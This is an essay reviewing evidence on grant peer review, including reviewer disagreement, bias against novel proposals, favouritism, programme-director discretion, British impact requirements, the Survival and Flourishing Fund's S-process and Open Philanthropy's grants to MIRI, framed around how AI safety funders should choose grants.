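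| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability, Forscher and colleagues | Two panels agree on a pair | Reliability, Erosheva and colleagues | Two panels agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 52% | 0.37 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56% | 0.64 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.78 | 78% |
| 12 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.88 | 84% |

The right-hand columns are probably the better guide to a whole pool of applications, which usually includes some that nobody would fund. The left-hand columns better fit an applicant near the funder's bar, who is competing with other good proposals. Reliabilities at other funders mostly fall within this range. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

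Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator. They speculate that this is because reviewers can simply count a researcher's publications and previous grants. Significance, the criterion closest to a path to impact, needed at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. A funder that gave more weight to the criteria that reviewers score consistently would make its decisions more predictable by rewarding track records. It would also more consistently reject newcomers, such as a theorist with no publications in the field.

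These studies show that reviewers can disagree widely even when they use official criteria. But none had a comparison group that judged the same proposals without a scoring scheme, so reviewers without criteria might have disagreed even more. The disagreement also has no obvious quick remedy. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they examined, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small associations with agreement.

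### What happened to novel proposals

Greater agreement would not help a heterodox applicant if reviewers shared a bias against her work. The best experimental evidence on this comes from an American medical school that was awarding prizes for research ideas on hormone-related disease. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on a single, very brief written impact criterion: "please assess the impact on disease care, patients, or research".

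To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what fraction of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. By a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. But the scores did not follow a straight line. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

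Even a smaller penalty can decide who wins a selective competition. Only 12 of the 150 proposals could win a prize, and the published figures imply that proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With those numbers, losing one point would cut a typical entrant's chance of winning from 8 percent to under 2 percent.

The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so the novelty estimate relies on 689 pairs of evaluators and proposals for which they could adjust for the author's publications, the topic, the length and other features. The estimate also doesn't show whether the evaluators were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel ideas may work less often, but they lean towards thinking that experts misjudge ideas outside the framework they know. If evaluators had recognised the novel proposals as long shots, some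 should have been excited and others dismissive, but scores for those proposals were no more spread out than for the rest. The ten-point scale may have contributed to this by capping high scores, as in the earlier comparison, where the cap put the strange project second.

Adding reviewers cannot fix a shared bias. If a proposal deserves a 7 and every reviewer takes off a point for strangeness, the average of a hundred reviews will still be close to 6. Hiding authors' names doesn't remove the bias either, since it appeared in this experiment even though the evaluators never saw the names. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about the limits of their own judgement, or giving them a separate measure of how novel each proposal is. A funder could do something similar by scoring novelty separately and reserving part of its budget for the most novel proposals that pass a minimum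 standard. This written criterion would protect unusual work, though applicants would soon learn to make their proposals sound more novel.

Evaluators in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, by about one point from the most distant topics to the closest. The researchers assigned proposals at random, so this effect is causal. It seems more likely that experts see more flaws than that they act out of self-interest, since close evaluators were not especially hard on novel work and the effect didn't vary with seniority. A heterodox applicant might therefore do slightly better with a reviewer from another specialty, who would miss some of the problems with her proposal, but she would still face the penalty for novelty, which was about the same at every distance.

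### Handing the rubric to a language model

A funder that wants its rubric read consistently could have a language model score every proposal. That would remove the differences between reviewers at little cost, even with 800 applications. Checking whether the scores are good is harder. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), which revisits older peer-review data, points out that low agreement among human reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them.

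The limit can be severe. If the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, a model that scored the quality of every proposal exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with that average (the square root of 0.2). At a reliability of 0.64, the correlation could reach 0.8. A funder that saw a correlation of 0.4 might therefore have a useless model or an excellent one. Choosing a model because it closely matches past reviewers would also be risky, since it might do so by marking down the same novel proposals. Applicants could at least test such a system more easily than a human panel. If the funder published the model and its instructions, an applicant could score her own proposal, change one sentence and see how the score changed. She could also learn how to raise her score without improving the research.

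### Grant terms and researchers' plans

The experiments so far concern evaluators, but in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research. They randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor chose the two most important changes from a list of five that the grant would allow, including riskier projects, faster work and less familiar topics.

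The effects were small. Doubling the length of a grant made professors about 4 percentage points less likely to choose faster work. On average, it did not make them noticeably more willing to take risks, but its effect on risk-taking was about 7 points larger for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Doubling the size of a grant made professors about 2 points more likely to expand ongoing projects. It also seemed to make them slightly less likely to pursue new directions, although that result could be chance because the study tested many effects. Changes of 15 to 30 percent, which are more realistic for funders, shifted choices by only 1 or 2 points.

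This modestly supports Karnofsky's preference for funding people with few strings attached. But many independent AI safety researchers have nothing like tenure, so a longer grant alone may not persuade them to attempt something that will probably fail. The evidence is also limited because only 3.3 percent of the professors contacted completed the survey, and they were predicting what they would do with hypothetical money.

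Myers and Tham did not vary impact criteria, and they deliberately described the grant as money that arrives without a competition. But criteria have much of their effect before any money is awarded, when a researcher decides whether to apply and how to present her idea. The survey therefore does not test the earlier calculation, in which the heterodox researcher redesigned her project to raise its score. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more by influencing who seeks the money than by influencing what recipients do with it. If impact criteria work the same way, a funder studying their effect would learn more from the people who never applied than from its grantees.

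### From medical panels to a few grantmakers

The reviewers in the medical experiments saw either no names or invented ones, whereas AI safety grantmakers often know the applicants. This gives grantmakers more opportunity for favouritism, so there is more bias for early criteria to correct. But in *Constructed Criteria*, setting criteria early worked only if participants didn't yet know whom they would judge. A grantmaker who sets weights in March may already know which of her acquaintances will apply in April, and what they are good at. Someone outside the funder could set the weights instead, or the funder could keep the same weights for several rounds.

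Agreement among AI safety grantmakers is also likely to look different, because they are few and often advise each other. They may behave more like one panel in constant discussion than like four separate panels. Their scores would then be consistent, but the mock panels show that discussion can bring a group into agreement without bringing it closer to another group's conclusions. An unorthodox applicant would also lose the one advantage that disagreement provides. When panels differ as much as those at NIH, a researcher rejected by one can reasonably hope for a different answer from another.

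The field could not make its reviews reliable simply by adding reviewers. If twelve people each spent an hour on each of 800 applications, the work would take 9,600 hours, or about six years of one person's time. On Hazell's estimate of the workforce, that is 10 to 20 percent of all the time AI safety grantmakers have in a year. Twelve reviews for each of the 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist would take only about 1,200 hours. Erosheva and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage process, in which reviewers first sort the whole pool and then compare only the best proposals. Extra reviews at the second stage would make the final ranking more reliable, but would not help a novel proposal that the first stage had rejected.

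An AI safety funder could also test early criteria. Its grantmakers could fix the weight of each criterion before reading a random half of the applications, and judge the other half as usual. The funder could then compare the share of grants in each half that went to people the grantmakers already knew. If that share were 30 percent under the usual method and 20 percent under early weights, the funder would need almost 600 grants for a good chance of detecting the difference. The Alignment Project's first round made 60 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 over about nine years, which would have been enough.

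## Records of grant decisions in science funding

Public science funders decide on thousands of applications a year, enough to reveal patterns that nobody could detect in one AI safety funder's grants. But they rarely release their reviewers' scores, and the first researchers to analyse a large set of real scores had to go to court to get them.

### Scores that a court made public

In the 1990s, women who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships succeeded less than half as often as men. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, medical researchers at Göteborg University, wanted to know whether reviewers were judging the women fairly, but the council refused to release the reviewers' scores. Swedish law gives individuals access to documents held by public authorities, with a few exceptions such as state security, so they appealed. In 1995 an administrative court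 ruled that the scores were official documents.

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) covers all 114 applicants for the 20 fellowships that the Swedish Medical Research Council offered in 1995. Five reviewers on one of 11 subject committees scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on three written criteria: scientific competence, relevance of the proposal and quality of its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores together and averaged the five results. Women scored between 5 and 10 percent lower than men on each criterion, and multiplying the scores widened this to a 19 percent gap in the final score (13.8 against 17.0). Sixteen of the 62 men and four of the 52 women won fellowships.

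The men might simply have had better research records. To check, Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's productivity in six ways. They counted the applicant's papers, added up the impact factors of the journals that published them (the number of citations an average paper in the journal receives in a year), and counted citations to the papers in 1994. They did each of these once for all papers and once for those on which the applicant was first author. They then compared the competence scores of applicants with similar records, adjusting for research field, university, education, committee and several other factors. Three of the six measures predicted the scores well enough to use, and all three gave similar results:

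| Measure of productivity | Extra competence points for being a man | Extra points for a tie to a committee member | Extra productivity needed to make up for lacking a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal impact, all papers | 0.21 | 0.22 | 67 impact points |
| Journal impact, first-author papers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 21 impact points |
| Citations to first-author papers | 0.23 | 0.23 | 42 citations in a year |

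On the first measure, the average applicant had 40 impact points. A woman needed 64 more points than a man to receive the same competence score, equivalent to about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. A tie to a committee member raised an applicant's score about as much as being a man did. The council didn't let reviewers score applicants they were associated with, but the other committee members still gave those applicants higher scores.

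The result for ties is less secure than the result for sex. Only about one applicant in eight had a tie, so the estimate rests on roughly 14 people. Applicants with ties had stronger records on average, and the bonus came on top of that. Their colleagues on the committee might have given it out of favouritism, or because they had knowledge of the applicants' merit that their publications didn't show. Wennerås and Wold couldn't tell which, because they had no information about how the applicants' later research turned out.

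The study is most useful for judging whether criteria bind a funder. Three criteria, a numerical scale, five reviewers per applicant and a conflict-of-interest rule had not prevented the bias. But the scores made it possible to prove the bias, because reviewers had scored competence separately and outsiders could compare those scores with publications. If the committees had recorded only that a proposal was "not competitive", nobody could have made that comparison.

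A rejected applicant couldn't have proved the bias from her own scores either, because a competence score of 2.2 might be fair. Wennerås and Wold needed everyone's scores, publications and ties. This suggests that an AI safety funder would reveal more about bias by publishing anonymised scores for a whole round than by sending each applicant her own, although some people in such a small field would still be recognisable. Private foundations also face no equivalent of the Swedish law, so they would have to volunteer the data. Wennerås and Wold report no large-scale departures of reviewers in Sweden after the court opened the scores to everyone, which may reassure funders who fear that their own reviewers would quit.

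The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions* reported the following year that the council had responded to the findings by having "drastically revised" how it awarded postdoctoral positions. Later Swedish data suggest that the bias against women was easier to remove than the advantage of having ties. Among later medical grant applicants, after adjusting for field and committee, women scored about 10 percent higher than comparable men, but applicants of either sex with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15 percent higher than those without one. The new criteria may explain the change in women's relative scores, but so may publicity, different reviewers or the different statistical method.

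Both analyses probably missed some ties because, as Sandstrom (2011) notes, they relied on committee members to report their own conflicts of interest. If members did not report some friendships, the applicants they knew were counted in the comparison group, which would make the measured bonus too small. Sandstrom also says that such studies are rare because the data are hard to get.

Other studies of sex bias have had mixed results. *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) updated the Swedish investigation with applicants for academic posts at the Karolinska Institute and again found an advantage for men, specifically European men. But an experiment with proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found little or no bias by race or sex in reviewers' initial scores. None of these studies measured how reviewers treat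 heterodox research. In the 1995 Swedish data, an applicant's field made no difference to the competence score, but the fields compared were all established medical ones.

### What a reviewer from the same field adds

A researcher who wants to separate favouritism from knowledge needs to know how good the rejected proposals were, as well as the funded ones. The economist Danielle Li found a way to estimate this for NIH. Her study comes closest to measuring what a funder gains and loses by listening to advisers who already know an applicant's work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. A working version, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method in detail, and the estimates below come from it unless otherwise stated.

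Li examined 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for NIH's main type of research grant. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH barred an applicant's colleagues, co-authors and former advisers from taking part in the decision, so most of these relationships were intellectual rather than personal.

Li measured the quality of each proposal by matching its title to papers that the applicant published within a year of the review, then counting how often other scientists later cited them. She could do this for unfunded proposals too, because NIH demands such strong preliminary results that applicants have often nearly finished the research by the time they apply, and they usually publish it even if NIH turns them down. The grant itself could hardly have produced the matched papers, since grants take months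 to arrive and papers take months to publish. As a check, Li compared funded and unfunded proposals with the same score and found that their measured quality was similar.

She still had to deal with the fact that good scientists get cited more, by reviewers as well as by everyone else. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar qualifications, but permanent members review many more proposals and have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent. In simplified form, her equation is:

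Chance of funding = *a*₁ × (number of related permanent members) + *a*₂ × (quality, if related to a permanent member) + *a*₃ × (quality) + other factors

The term *a*₁ measures bias, the advantage that related applicants get regardless of quality, and *a*₂ measures expertise, or how much more closely the committee's decisions follow quality when a permanent member knows the applicant's work.

An additional related permanent member on the committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21 percent. Li attributes 0.5 points of that increase to bias, roughly the effect of improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with a related permanent member were also better at recognising good work. An extra 100 future citations ordinarily raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points, compared with 1.09 points, or about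 60 percent more, when the committee had such a member.

Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated related applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3 percent for the published version. The committees' knowledge therefore improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li writes in the published paper that the benefits "weakly dominate".

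Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, which could skew the result in either direction. A reviewer might support a neglected project in her own field because she rightly sees value that other scientists don't, and Li's method could count that as bias. Li replies that if this were happening, citations should predict funding less well for related applicants, but they predicted it better. However, if a whole discipline undervalues some kind of research, later citations will reflect the same prejudice as the reviewers' decisions, making the reviewers look well informed. This makes the study especially hard to apply to unorthodox work.

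Li's estimate also concerns the average grant, and the gains were uneven. In the published version, an additional related permanent member raised the best quarter of proposals' chances of funding by nearly 2 percentage points and made no clear difference to the worst quarter. For scientists who had never held an NIH grant, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether a related reviewer helped. Li's suggested explanation is that a newcomer's early papers usually have a senior co-author, and reviewers who cite them may know only the senior scientist's work.

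About four in ten applicants had no related reviewer. They received neither the favouritism nor the more accurate reading of their work, so an excellent proposal from this group had less chance of standing out. A researcher with an unfamiliar alignment agenda would probably be in the same position, and could lose out despite the average gain of 2 to 3 percent. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li also worried that, in the longer term, researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research or applications. A study of submitted applications can't measure that effect.

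The choice of committee mattered more than whether reviewers knew the applicant. On a typical committee, a proposal that was one standard deviation better had a 6.3 percent higher chance of funding. On committees at the 75th percentile, the figure was 13.3 percent. On the bottom quarter to a third of committees, proposals that were better as judged by citations were less likely to be funded. Those committees might have been supporting new investigators or pursuing some other goal that citations don't measure. All the committees used the same five written criteria. If AI safety grantmakers vary as much, a funder might improve its grants more by finding out which of them choose well than by deciding how much to rely on personal knowledge of applicants.

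Grantmakers who use trusted advisers to fund AI safety often know applicants personally, while NIH excluded reviewers with the closest ties to applicants. Someone who has worked with an applicant probably knows more about her than someone who has only cited her papers, but also has more reason to favour her. Li's study doesn't show which effect is larger for these closer ties. The Swedish study included closer ties but didn't measure later success, so neither study settles whether an AI safety funder should consult an applicant's friends.

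### Programme directors who overruled the scores

The committees in Li's study mostly controlled the outcome, because NIH institutes funded more than 96 percent of grants in order of score. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that supports risky energy technology, instead lets a single programme director overrule the reviewers. Programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each one designs a programme around a technical goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's head formally decides but nearly always agrees, so the director has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

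ARPA-E also collects outside reviews, so researchers can see when a director departs from them. For most programmes in the data, reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact on the agency's mission, its scientific merit, the applicants' qualifications and the management plan. Many calls for proposals gave the weights in advance, most commonly 30 percent for each of the first three criteria and 10 percent for the last. Applicants could reply briefly to reviewers' comments before the director chose, and ARPA-E didn't promise that the choice would follow the weighted total.

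Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme that funded *N* projects, they identified the *N* proposals with the highest average scores. Among 165 completed projects, 55 percent were outside that group. The figure would have been close to 69 percent if directors had ignored the scores, so directors agreed with the reviewers somewhat more often than chance.

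Directors were especially likely to choose a proposal that at least one reviewer loved. A low score from another reviewer made little difference once Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the highest score. Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that reviewers disagreed about, although this result was no longer statistically significant without the proposals that had only one or two reviews. Such a director might have funded the unusual project with one strong supporter in the earlier voting example.

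Reviewers used the word "creative" in only 2 percent of written reviews, but it predicted funding even among proposals with the same average score. If one of three reviewers used it, the chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher. Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one striking result is less surprising, but this one was fairly strong. Scores for merit and impact also predicted directors' choices, while scores for qualifications and management had little or no relationship to those choices, which should encourage newcomers with a good idea and a thin record.

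It is less clear that directors were choosing heterodox research. Reviewers can disagree about a proposal that isn't novel, and Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied no more for very novel proposals than for others. Some controversial proposals may have been conventional projects with an obvious flaw that one reviewer missed. ARPA-E's directors also wanted a mix of technical approaches, so some low-scoring projects may have won funding because they filled a gap in that mix.

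The low-scoring projects performed about as well as the others on early indicators, but the estimates are imprecise. The table compares projects below the average-score cutoff with those above it. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
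| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private funding, a new company or other market progress | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the above | 75% | +4.2 points | −10 to +18 |

These ranges include no difference, but also quite large differences in both directions. When Goldstein and Kearney instead ranked proposals by their lowest score, projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. That could be chance, since it was one of only two exceptions among 15 comparisons, or it may be that a harsh reviewer sometimes spots a real problem.

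A larger difficulty is that nobody observed what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. Suppose the scores would have selected ten projects. A director keeps five with a 60 percent chance of success each, drops five with a 70 percent chance, and adds five low-scoring projects with a 60 percent chance. The low-scoring projects should succeed about as often as the ones she kept, but her choices have made the programme worse. If the five she dropped had only a 40 percent chance, her choices would have improved the programme, but the observed results would look the same. Li's method of tracking rejected proposals through later publications might help, but it would work badly for early-stage ideas, because applicants may never pursue them without the grant.

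The outcomes were also measured early. Even the oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended, while ARPA-E hopes to change the American energy system over decades. One enormous success could eventually justify its discretion, as Karnofsky's argument for hits-based giving would predict, but that success may never come. For AI safety, the results make it harder to argue that overruling reviewers is obviously reckless, but they don't show that it leads to better grants.

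Staff who are free to overrule reviewers don't always do so. The US National Science Foundation once let its programme staff award small exploratory grants without normal peer review. They could spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget this way but spent about 0.6 percent, according to the Good Science Project, even though an evaluation judged the programme highly successful at supporting transformative research. Goldstein and Kearney point out that ARPA-E's staff serve short terms, which removes the incentive to build a career on safe choices, and the staff described a culture of risk-taking. If a funder gave each grantmaker a small unrestricted budget to help theorists who score badly, most of the money might go unspent unless the funder also encouraged grantmakers to take risks.

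ARPA-E's criteria had published weights but left staff free to decide which projects to fund. Because the agency kept the scores, Goldstein and Kearney could count how often staff departed from them and describe what the chosen projects had in common. An AI safety funder could do the same without limiting its grantmakers' discretion. It would then have a record of how often they rejected high-scoring strangers in favour of low-scoring acquaintances, which ARPA-E's data couldn't show because identifying details had been removed.

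### Impact requirements in British research funding

Britain has tried two kinds of impact criterion nationally, one for the past effects of research and one for its possible future effects. The first is part of the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic assessment that helps determine how much public research money each university receives. Since 2014, university departments have submitted case studies of how their research changed something outside academia, such as medical practice or the law. Panels of academics and research users grade each case for reach and significance. Impact counted for 20 percent of the marks in 2014 and 25 percent in 2021.

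In 2014, a department that entered 20 researchers normally submitted 80 publications, worth 65 percent of its marks, and three case studies, worth 16 percent. Each case study therefore counted for about 5.3 percent, more than six times the 0.8 percent for each publication. This gave departments a strong reason to hire and support people whose work had visible effects. But because the department needed only three case studies, most of its researchers could continue with work of no obvious practical use. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a similar division of labour.

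The second requirement, Pathways to Impact, gave individual researchers less room. For about a decade, applicants to the British research councils had to write a separate statement of who might benefit from their project and how they would help that happen. This is close to what AI safety funders mean by a theory of impact. A pure mathematician had to describe some benefit from her own proposal and couldn't rely on a colleague's success. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) reports interviews with academics in Britain and Australia, some of whom described exaggerating or inventing impacts to satisfy funders. The interviews show that the problem Elizabeth described also occurs in established sciences, but they don't show how common it is.

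The difference between the two requirements matters for exploratory AI safety research, because an applicant has to predict a project's use before doing the work, while a department can wait to see which of its projects turn out to be useful and assessors can check the evidence. A funder could adopt the British retrospective approach by rewarding groups whose past research had influenced AI developers or other researchers, without requiring a forecast for every new project. But this would favour established groups, because a new group has no past effects to report. It would also reward influence on AI developers more readily than research that developers ignored but should have used.

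In March 2020 the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation, dropped the separate Pathways to Impact statement, though it still expected applicants to consider impact in the rest of their proposals. How much either requirement had changed what British researchers chose to study is hard to determine. Both applied across the country, so there was no similar group of exempt British academics to compare. The case studies are little help because universities selected them for success, and nobody wrote one about a theoretical project that a researcher decided not to propose. Comparing research before and after Pathways to Impact ended is also difficult, because the pandemic began to redirect research across the country that same month.

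## Accounts of funding through recommenders, advisers and reputation

Much of what outsiders know about how trusted advisers choose AI safety grants comes from the advisers themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published an unusually detailed account in 2021, after he and five other recommenders distributed $9.6 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has been a recommender three times since. He disagrees deeply with effective altruism, which shaped how most of his colleagues thought about giving, so he may describe their reasoning less kindly than they would, but he praises their honesty and effort.

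### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that funders and recommenders can use it to simulate many ways of delegating the money. In 2021 it had roughly these steps:

1. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, picked candidates he thought would make good recommenders and chose among them partly at random. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people.
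2. The recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about that applicant but could not otherwise discuss it or give it money.
3. For each application, a recommender entered how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before more became worthless, and how quickly the value fell in between.
4. Over several long meetings, the recommenders discussed their most important disagreements and revised their numbers.
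5. The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. The largest share was about twice the smallest.
6. Software took turns on the recommenders' behalf. On each turn it gave $1,000 to whichever project that recommender valued most at that point, until the money ran out.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has stayed the same, apart from a new preliminary round that filters applications.

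Nobody averages the recommenders' opinions, and this can make a large difference to unusual projects. Suppose three recommenders each direct $100,000. An unorthodox theory project could use up to $60,000, while an interpretability group and a training programme could each use up to $150,000. Recommender A likes the theory project best, and B and C think it is worthless. For simplicity, each project's value per dollar stays constant until it has all the money it can use.

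| Project | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Average | Grant if the highest averages win | Grant under the S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterodox theory | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.3 | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| Training | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.0 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

A gives her first $60,000 to the theory project and the rest to interpretability. B gives everything to interpretability, and C gives everything to training. The theory project gets all the money it can use, although a funder that ranked projects by average score would have given it nothing.

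B and C could not have stopped this even if they had thought the project dangerous, because the formula treated useless and harmful projects the same way. Mowshowitz thought this went too far and suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that their colleagues could see. At first, any recommender who disagreed with a grant could keep it off the fund's public list. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power, because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse the grant.

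In practice, though, recommenders listened to each other's objections. Mowshowitz recalls several organisations that someone initially wanted to fund but that got nothing after others argued they were harmful. Under the formula, a lone supporter can still fund a project, but she has to be willing to do so after hours of discussion with people who think she is wrong.

The project also needs a supporter on the panel. If one in ten potential recommenders would rank it first, a panel of six independently chosen people has a 47 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶), compared with 10 percent for a single grantmaker. If the six come from the same circle and tend to agree, the panel's chance falls back towards 10 percent. Mowshowitz felt that only one of his five colleagues shared many of his concerns about effective altruism, so the 2021 panel was probably less varied than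 six people chosen independently.

Conflict-of-interest rules can also remove a project's only supporter. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and believes this cost it a decent amount of money. A popular applicant can usually make up the loss through other recommenders, but if A had been a friend of the theorist in the example, the theory project would have received nothing.

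### What won money in 2021

Mowshowitz lists ten things that helped an organisation win money, not all of which he approved of. One was a "legible impact story" that fitted an existing cause. A group that planned to write AI policy papers, or simply to gain influence, could usually convince recommenders that it was doing something useful, though he doubted that such influence always achieved anything. He describes a conventional wisdom within effective altruism about which activities counted as impact.

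The recommenders were therefore applying impact criteria, though applicants had no official list of them. This weakens the idea that heterodox researchers can avoid having to give a theory of impact by applying to recommenders instead of funders with written criteria. In 2021, a theorist whose work didn't fit a familiar account of impact had the same problem she would have had with published criteria, but was less likely to find out about it.

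Association with insiders was also on the list. Insiders were more likely to know that the fund existed and how to approach it. Recommenders had little time, so they relied heavily on their existing impressions of people or on the word of someone they trusted. Familiar affiliations also reassured them. Over half the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, although the fund has no formal connection to the movement. That figure alone doesn't prove favouritism, because such organisations may have submitted most of the applications or the best ones.

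Reputation could also count against an applicant. Mowshowitz writes that a vague sentence doubting an organisation's competence could do it considerable damage. Applicants can't correct such a remark if they never hear it. He also writes that some applicants suffered because of things they had done or people they had associated with. He accepts that funders need some way to keep out bad actors, but says this "wasn't exactly a robust justice system".

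Mowshowitz published his list partly because he thinks obscurity favours insiders. He argues that applicants may behave more honestly if nobody knows how a process works, but that in practice some people always know because they have friends inside. Defenders of published criteria make a similar argument, and Mowshowitz had seen from the inside how funding works without them.

His advice to ask for a lot of money shows how much this kind of knowledge could be worth. By default, the software modelled the value of each extra dollar to an applicant as falling in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. Suppose a recommender keeps giving until the next dollar does half as much good as the first. An applicant who needs $200,000 and says so gets $100,000. If she says she could use $400,000, she gets the $200,000 she needs. Recommenders could adjust for this, but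 Mowshowitz thought they hadn't fully done so. An outsider who asked for exactly what she needed would therefore have received less than if she had known to ask for more.

Money was so plentiful that year that each recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mostly had to convince somebody that her project was better than nothing. By 2026 the fund had more money but also much better applications, and Mowshowitz would happily have directed far more than the round contained. Projects now have to compete with one another, so an applicant gains more from having a recommender who ranks her project near the top.

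Recommenders also have less time for each application than they used to. In 2026, more than 200 applications remained after the preliminary round, and the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, in some rounds several times more, and still found that nobody could keep so many applications in mind. Recommenders in that position will probably rely even more on what they already know about an applicant.

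### Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The S-process rounds involve many applicants and few published reasons. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, went to a single heterodox group over four years and came with published explanations. Most AI researchers at the time studied systems that learn from data, while MIRI worked on mathematical questions about ideal reasoners, such as how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Its researchers believed that developers would need to understand such basics before they could make very capable AI reliably safe.

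| Year | Grant | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Reviews of MIRI's papers by outside academics and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very favourable new review, despite continuing doubts |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years, about $1.5 million of it from another donor | The same committee |

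In 2016 Open Philanthropy explained at length why it was funding MIRI and published anonymised reviews of three of MIRI's papers. Its advisers were unimpressed by the work they reviewed, which they compared to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also doubted that the agenda would reduce risk much compared with other research. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it wanted more, and more varied, research on AI safety, thought MIRI might improve, and credited the group with having described the alignment problem early.

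The much larger 2017 grant followed a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, its method for assigning those probabilities. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding by the field and by at least one of its close advisers. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but the review persuaded Open Philanthropy that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other AI safety work. By then it had also funded several other AI safety groups, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

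This decision was based on reputation, but it was unusually open, because anyone could see that one admired reviewer had outweighed the general opinion. The explanation also created the kind of commitment that Schauer describes, since another group with a strange agenda and one distinguished supporter could have cited it and asked for the same treatment.

From 2019, Open Philanthropy set the amounts through its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. It wrote that its view of the arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little, and that the committee's aggregated judgements had determined the figure. A rival group would find this explanation much harder to contest. It could dispute the claim that logical induction was exceptional, or argue that its own work was just as good, but it couldn't tell why the committee chose $2.65 million instead of $1 million.

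Outside review had also become harder. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, fearing that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Academics couldn't assess unreleased papers, so anyone who wanted to fund this work had to rely largely on trust. A rubric that gave points for published results would have penalised MIRI for taking a safety precaution.

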